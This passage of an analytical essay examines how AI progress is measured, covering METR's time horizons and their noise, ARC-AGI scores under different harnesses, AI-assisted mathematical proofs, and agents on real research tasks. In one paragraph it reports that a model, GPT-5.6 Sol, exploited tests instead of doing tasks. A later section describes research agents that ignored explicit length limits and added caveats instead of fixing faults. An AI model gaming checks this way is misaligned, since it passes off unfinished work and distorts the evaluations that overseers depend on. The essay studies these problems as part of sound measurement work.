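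| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR gets these intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of the results. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks runs from under two hours to 21 hours. METR's author writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

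The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR had to use the old estimates for models before GPT-4. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 (107 to 161), and for models since 2024, from 109 to 89. The estimates for early models went down and those for recent models went up, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

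The change of software mattered less. When METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, Opus 4.5's horizon went from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its harness suited them.

A month later, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to set an upper limit, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May, METR added its warning about values above 16 hours.

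### Why one model's value moves so much

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program and examined how much other choices affected the results. The program had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's published horizon had earlier risen from 289 minutes to 320, and a table that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data in October gives it as about 4.9 hours (294 minutes).

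Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

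METR tried about ten other ways to fit the data. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, with the largest effects on Opus 4.6. Changes that large would lower Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 289 minutes to 188 and raise its 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 54. With a 50% horizon of 188 minutes, Ord's constant failure rate gives an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, so much of the gap between Ord's curve and METR's could come from how METR fits the top of its curve.

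A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon as much as the choice of curve can. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a problem that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks the results are probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at problems that involve optimising a program.

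The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses within a factor of four. Tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions.

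To estimate the effect of noise in the task times, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. With this correction and only the private tasks, most versions of the curve gave a horizon of a little over five hours, at the bottom edge of the published interval. Reasonable analyses of one model's results thus differ by more than a factor of two. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these factors.

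Cheating caused a far larger spread in METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some attempts, the model exploited the test instead of doing the task. Its time horizon was 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

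None of the three treatments suits every purpose. Someone who wants the work done should count cheating as failure, since a program that passes the tests without doing the job is useless. But a model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so the low figure can understate its capability. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded on them about as often as on other tasks of the same length, which is probably false if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The 270-hour figure comes entirely from extending the curve, since no task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours.

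### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus argues that measuring a model by the time its tasks take humans is a flawed premise, though he praises the care with which METR built and vetted its problems. To counter the broader claims people drew from the chart, he gives the example of circling the r's in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds. The example also shows why human time could fail as a measure. If models failed many tasks that people find quick and solved many that people find slow, plotting success against human time would not produce a meaningful curve.

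On METR's tasks, human time does predict success fairly well, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other factors matter too. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by letting the data decide how human time relates to difficulty. In the simpler of their two models,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$. METR's curve makes $f$ a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian allow any smooth curve that never falls, as long as it is the same for every AI model. Both of their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, on all twelve measures they used.

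The fitted $f$ rises almost in a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the first increase came between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of about 40. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

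Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their plot of the abilities $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's method may therefore measure general ability on its tasks more accurately than it measures the length of the tasks a model can do.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize a mistake. He also thinks METR timed the tasks using a tiny, biased sample of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

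METR largely agrees about the tasks. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of a professional's work, and it compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when they relied on automatic tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts the chart with data from inside companies. One example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

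On the timings, METR replies that its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That shows they are skilled, but four attempts per task is still a small sample. METR also accepts that the best engineers would be faster. Using ordinary averages of the times instead of geometric means would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. Counting those attempts would raise the estimates further.

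Witkin's complaint about timings undermines the individual horizons much more than the trend. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. His complaint about realism could also apply to the trend, because progress might be slower on messy work than on clean tasks, however accurately METR times them.

### Other kinds of task

METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The METR author estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over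 several orders of magnitude, so a time horizon for AI is meaningful only if the kind of task is specified.

The method does not work for some collections of tasks. On video understanding, METR found only a weak relation between human time and success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why the relation fails. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. These results support Marcus more strongly than the strawberry example does, because the relation is weak or missing across whole sets of tasks, some of them close to METR's own field.

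Test conditions also affect the rate of growth. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons doubled only about once a year. The doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across fields, though several fields had few benchmarks. The horizon estimates were noisy, but the trend held in every check in the study, including leaving out any one model or benchmark. A doubling time of a few months therefore applies to models that are allowed to reason at length and use tools.

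*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's curve and an exponential curve like Ord's to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats a horizon as a summary of one model's results on one benchmark, dependent on who supplied the human times, rather than as a fixed property of the model.

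### Longer tasks and the trend since 2025

METR released TH2, its replacement for the exhausted tasks, on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse than people on them.

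The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If a working week is 40 hours, the new horizon is also close to the 46 hours that Ho and colleagues' formula gives for Astra's score on Epoch's index. The agreement is encouraging because they based the formula on much weaker models, but "about a working week" is too imprecise to test it closely.

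Before this update, METR's author had argued that the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any single horizon and was much better supported by the data. The original tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in some of the times have little effect on the slope. The same errors matter much more over short periods. In Lee's round figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 had one of 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be 6 months instead of 3, but the doubling time since GPT-4 would rise only from about 4.7 months to 5.4.

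| Doubling time | If Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | If Opus 4.6 is at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since GPT-4 (35 months) | 4.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Since GPT-5 (6 months) | 3 months | 6 months |

A twofold error, well within METR's interval, changes the long-run doubling time by about three weeks but doubles the short-run one. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally. METR's Tom Cunningham raised a related worry about 2025. Most of the long tasks had no human timings, so if experts' guesses of how long they take were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress had accelerated.

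Including Astra extends the recent period. The horizon grew from GPT-5's 3 hours to Astra's 40 hours in 13 months, which is 3.7 doublings, or one every three and a half months. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the doubling time would be 4.7 months. It would match the original study's seven months only if the true horizon were about 11 hours, little more than a quarter of the reported value. Random errors in the human times would mostly average out over many tasks, so an overestimate that large would have to come from a consistent bias. METR will find such a bias hard to detect, because checking the length of a week-long task means paying several skilled people to spend a week on it.

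## Testing reasoning and generalisation

METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and pretraining loss can't separate reasoning from recall, because none of them includes how far a task is from the training data. METR's method uses only how long a task takes people and whether the model succeeded. Two models could therefore both have a time horizon of 40 hours, even if one was trained on thousands of programs much like METR's tasks and the other was trained on nothing similar and works out each task from scratch. Epoch's index uses only benchmark scores, and pretraining loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the next token.

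Generalisation is success on tasks that differ from those seen in training, and it comes in degrees. A model generalises a little if it applies a familiar method to new numbers, more if it combines familiar methods in an unfamiliar way, and more still if it finds a method that appears nowhere in its training data. Repeating a stored answer doesn't count. The claim that a model generalises therefore means little unless someone says how far. Outsiders can rarely measure how much a task differs from the training data, because companies keep most of that data private, but they can try to control the difference when they design a test.

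### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that a high level of skill is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a single task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his measure is roughly

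$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples don't already supply. If the test only repeats the examples, the difficulty is zero, and success adds nothing to measured intelligence. Suppose Ana reaches a certain standard at a new card game after 20 games and Ben reaches it after 2,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same small amount of relevant knowledge, Ana is up to a hundred times more intelligent by this measure.

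Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a language model, because he defines it using the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general procedure can find that length. The definition is more useful as advice to test designers to choose tasks that need little prior knowledge and that nobody has practised.

Chollet's distinction matters for jobs that nobody has prepared the model to do. A company that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care how a model became good at processing them.

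### Familiar problems with changes

One way to control the distance is to change a well-known problem. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the GSM8K word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model did at least slightly worse when the numbers changed, though GPT-4o lost less than one point. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In a problem about counting kiwis, some models subtracted five kiwis when told that those five were smaller than average. With remarks like this, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17 points, and weaker models lost much more.

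GPT-4o solved most of the new versions, whereas a model that had only memorised the answers would have failed nearly all of them. But the added remark exposed a habit of using every number in a problem, which can work well on school problems because they seldom contain a useless number.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, made a larger change, altering 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some wrong answers came from applying the original method anyway, although the altered problems may also have been harder.

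Each new edition of an exam can also serve as an altered version of the last. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition but the models did worse, as one would expect if the models' training data included some of the 2024 questions.

Newer models can still fail on changes of this kind. The car wash question looks like an ordinary question about whether to walk a short distance, but one detail reverses the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed or failed depending on the prompt, so its failures seem to come more from a habitual response that some prompts prevent than from an inability to do the reasoning.

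### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee and her colleagues at Apple wanted to make problems harder without changing the reasoning required, so they used puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

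Shojaee and colleagues found that models that answered without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning, then wrote less as they approached the size at which they failed, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. When the prompt included the solution method, the models failed at about the same size as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

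Critics soon replied that the models had reached their token limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that a Tower of Hanoi answer takes about 10 tokens per move, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. But eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain the failures there. The reply therefore attributes them to a tendency to cut long answers short, and quotes outputs that give the reason for stopping as "to avoid making this too long".

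A small, fixed chance of error on each move is a simpler explanation than a limit or a tendency. One wrong move ruins the answer, so this chance is enough to make the success rate collapse as the puzzle grows, as with the exact-match scores that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

| Chance of getting each move right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
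| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |

This also explains why giving the models the solution method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out gains nothing from being told it. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles.

The models can also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and with a tool to run it they would not have to list the moves themselves. Whether they "can solve" ten disks therefore depends on whether the harness lets them run code. But the program is weak evidence of reasoning, because it is a standard programming textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

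Another objection is that some of the river puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were four or more pairs, but with six or more pairs that puzzle has no solution, so it makes no sense to mark a model wrong for failing it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

The model's failure on the river puzzle is the best evidence in the study for the sceptical view. The same model could produce 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so the length of the answer wasn't the problem. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web and seldom appeared in the model's training data. They acknowledge that puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning. The river puzzle may also be harder move for move, because it requires the solver to look ahead and backtrack,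 while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing the next move.

### Tasks built to be unfamiliar

Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and gives its history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

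| Version | Released | Early result for AI | Best result by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: short grid puzzles | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles with more steps | March 2025 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | March 2026 | 0.5% (at release) | 100% |

The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. For five years, making models larger did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 75% at $200 a task and 88% at over $1,000 a task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). A year later, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at 49 cents a task. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that reasoning at the time of use gave models an ability to handle new tasks that they had not gained from pretraining alone.

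A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general ability, though. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition, its score on ARC-AGI-1 reflects a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle.

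The foundation believes that the large models have also been trained on puzzles like ARC's, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can use a model to generate puzzles similar to the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of them. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to colours by ARC's numbers for them, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor those numbers. The private tasks were still secret, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for training on similar puzzles to help.

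ARC-AGI-3 tries to prevent this. The solver plays a game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation made the private games deliberately different from the 25 public ones. If people typically need $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above the human standard. Twice as many actions earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes the first four and never the last can get at most 67%. A total of 63% could therefore come from a model that fails the last level of nearly every game, or from one that finishes everything with about 26% more actions than people need.

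The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Success on the earlier versions of ARC-AGI, which use grids, didn't carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Either the games require abilities that the grids don't, or much of the success on the grids came from practice with grids.

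### One model, two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on 55 private games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different reasoning settings.

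| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helped with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest. Limited memory seems to have held it back, because a player that forgets its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each turn, and thinking harder only partly makes up for that.

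OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history when the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

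ARC Prize has good reason to distrust some harnesses. In one of its early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied part of the intelligence themselves. The adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for these games and uses features that any developer can switch on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. It arguably also allows a fairer comparison with the human testers, who remembered what they had been thinking. ARC Prize responds that a truly general system should be able to manage with visible notes alone.

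Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems. The 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol both come from a standard harness, so they are the right scores for comparing the two models. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with its memory intact. The Next Web notes that press reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different setups.

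Most of the progress from Sol to Astra didn't come from the harness. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra scored 99.9% on the private games under similar conditions.

It is harder to tell whether Astra generalised or had practised. The case for generalisation is that it had never seen the private games and had no instructions, yet used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation to track objects and plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising how efficiently the model learns new environments.

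But the score counts only the actions taken inside the game, while Chollet's definition divides by all relevant experience, including training. Two models that both needed 50 actions would get the same score, even if one had trained on a million similar games and the other on none. By September, developers had known the format for almost six months.

Witness, a private test made up of puzzle games, gives some support to the sceptics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same kind,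 though he can't identify the training data. Kamradt replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison provides no evidence about Astra.

### Problems without a known answer

Open mathematical problems rule out the simplest form of recall because there is no existing solution to copy. In an early case, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt said GPT-5 had solved a problem in algebraic geometry without human help, using techniques from a different part of the field. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported the result. By late November 2026, people working with AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems in under three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

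The Riemann Hypothesis is the most famous of them. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. Other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, which addresses the concern that a Lean proof might prove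 the wrong statement. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize, but this is more because of its rules than because of doubts about the logic. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as part of the same work.

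Other claims have less support. OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, and mathematicians have since studied it in detail. For two other results, the source is the company itself. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks. Anthropic says it settled an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, a claim thezvi mentions in one line.

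A new proof may still consist of old ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it relied on something "completely different". James Maynard, also a mathematician at Oxford, has pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. That should make it easier to tell how much of it is new.

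Mathematicians also solve many problems by combining known ideas, so a proof made this way still counts as reasoning. The view that language models only retrieve what they have read can't explain such a proof, because it is very different from a stored answer.

The proof is less useful as a measure of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach, though he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. So the result is a lower bound on what Claude can do with an expert mathematician and a large, unstated budget.

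### General reasoning, or answers a computer can check

All these successes come from fields in which a computer can check the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that this is to be expected, because reasoning models can automate any field that their training data covers well and that gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It said the models' ability drops outside those fields, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way.

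The argument has a plausible mechanism behind it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that marks answers, so developers can produce unlimited practice in mathematics, programming and grid puzzles, but not in diplomacy. It would also explain why progress is so uneven. When Astra came out, its score on the research firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was the same as its predecessor's, and The Next Web reports that it got worse at banking support and at reasoning over long documents. An eightfold rise in a score for general learning ability ought to show up more widely than that. (The firm replaced the index with a harder version a day later, so the old one may have had too little room left to show a gain.)

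The opposing case starts from the fact that Lean doesn't check whether a valid step leads to anything useful, and in mathematics almost none do. To prove the Riemann Hypothesis, someone had to decide which intermediate results were worth proving long before any program could confirm that the plan would work. Alpöge made some of those decisions, but by his account Claude made many that went beyond his own command of the subject. If so, training on computer-checkable answers has produced judgment that extends to questions a computer can't check.

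Astra's games support the same conclusion. Astra had to guess the goal before it could get any sign of having reached it. But the games are still small, closed worlds with fixed rules, which ARC Prize cites in explaining why it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

Success is also much easier to measure where a computer can check it, so models' abilities may be less one-sided than the record suggests. For example, thezvi quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get models to write good prose, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at it. Nobody can settle their disagreement by running a program. A lack of proven success at writing or management is therefore weak evidence that models can't reason about them.

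The two views imply different results on tasks that an examiner can mark but the model can't check as it works. One example is forecasting the results of unpublished experiments, which the examiner already has. If models are strong only where they get exact feedback, the models that are best at mathematics should do little better on such forecasts than earlier models. If their reasoning is general, they should do better, even in fields where nobody has built a program to train them.

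## From benchmark tasks to real work

In November 2026 METR gave models two tasks of this kind. One was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored, and the other was to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks because automating AI research would require this sort of judgment.

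The results fit the view that models are strong mainly where they get exact feedback, but are weak evidence for it. The results measure the models' current ability rather than their rate of improvement, and older models might have done far worse. METR's researchers also design evaluations professionally, so they probably reject many of one another's ideas.

### What a self-contained task leaves out

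In 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI considered why people still wrote their own emails. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models could already produce a plausible one in seconds. The writer looked through a year of received emails and found that a model would usually have lacked the information to answer them. For example, a reply about a job depended on whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free, and a follow-up to a conversation depended on what the two people had said.

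Access to a calendar would supply some of this. For much of the rest, a company would have to record its conversations, which raises privacy problems. Benchmark designers avoid the difficulty by putting everything the model needs into the instructions, which are 3,000 words long for METR's payment-matching task. In a real firm, somebody has to work out those instructions by asking colleagues who may disagree, and that could be most of the work. Having to coordinate or compete with others would probably make tasks harder still, as METR acknowledges in a passage Witkin quotes.

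Real tasks also have requirements that nobody writes into a test. Maintainers of open-source projects have to maintain the code they accept, so they care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. They rejected half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research. At that rate, a model that scores 80% on the tests would get about 40% of its fixes accepted. Some of the rejected fixes are still useful, though. Maintainers turn down code from people too, usually with comments. An agent on SWE-bench submits once and gets no feedback, but it might well fix the problem if it received such comments.

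In research, it can take weeks to learn that an idea was bad. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 experiment in which Peter Kirgis and others at Princeton gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

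The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never changed course after that. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But some failures in the logs, such as ignoring explicit length limits, don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

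### What OpenAI's agents complete

The most detailed public data on agents in a workplace come from OpenAI, whose researchers delegate work to agents all day. According to OpenAI, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates below vary greatly with the kind of work. They come from OpenAI's report and two news articles on it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

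| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

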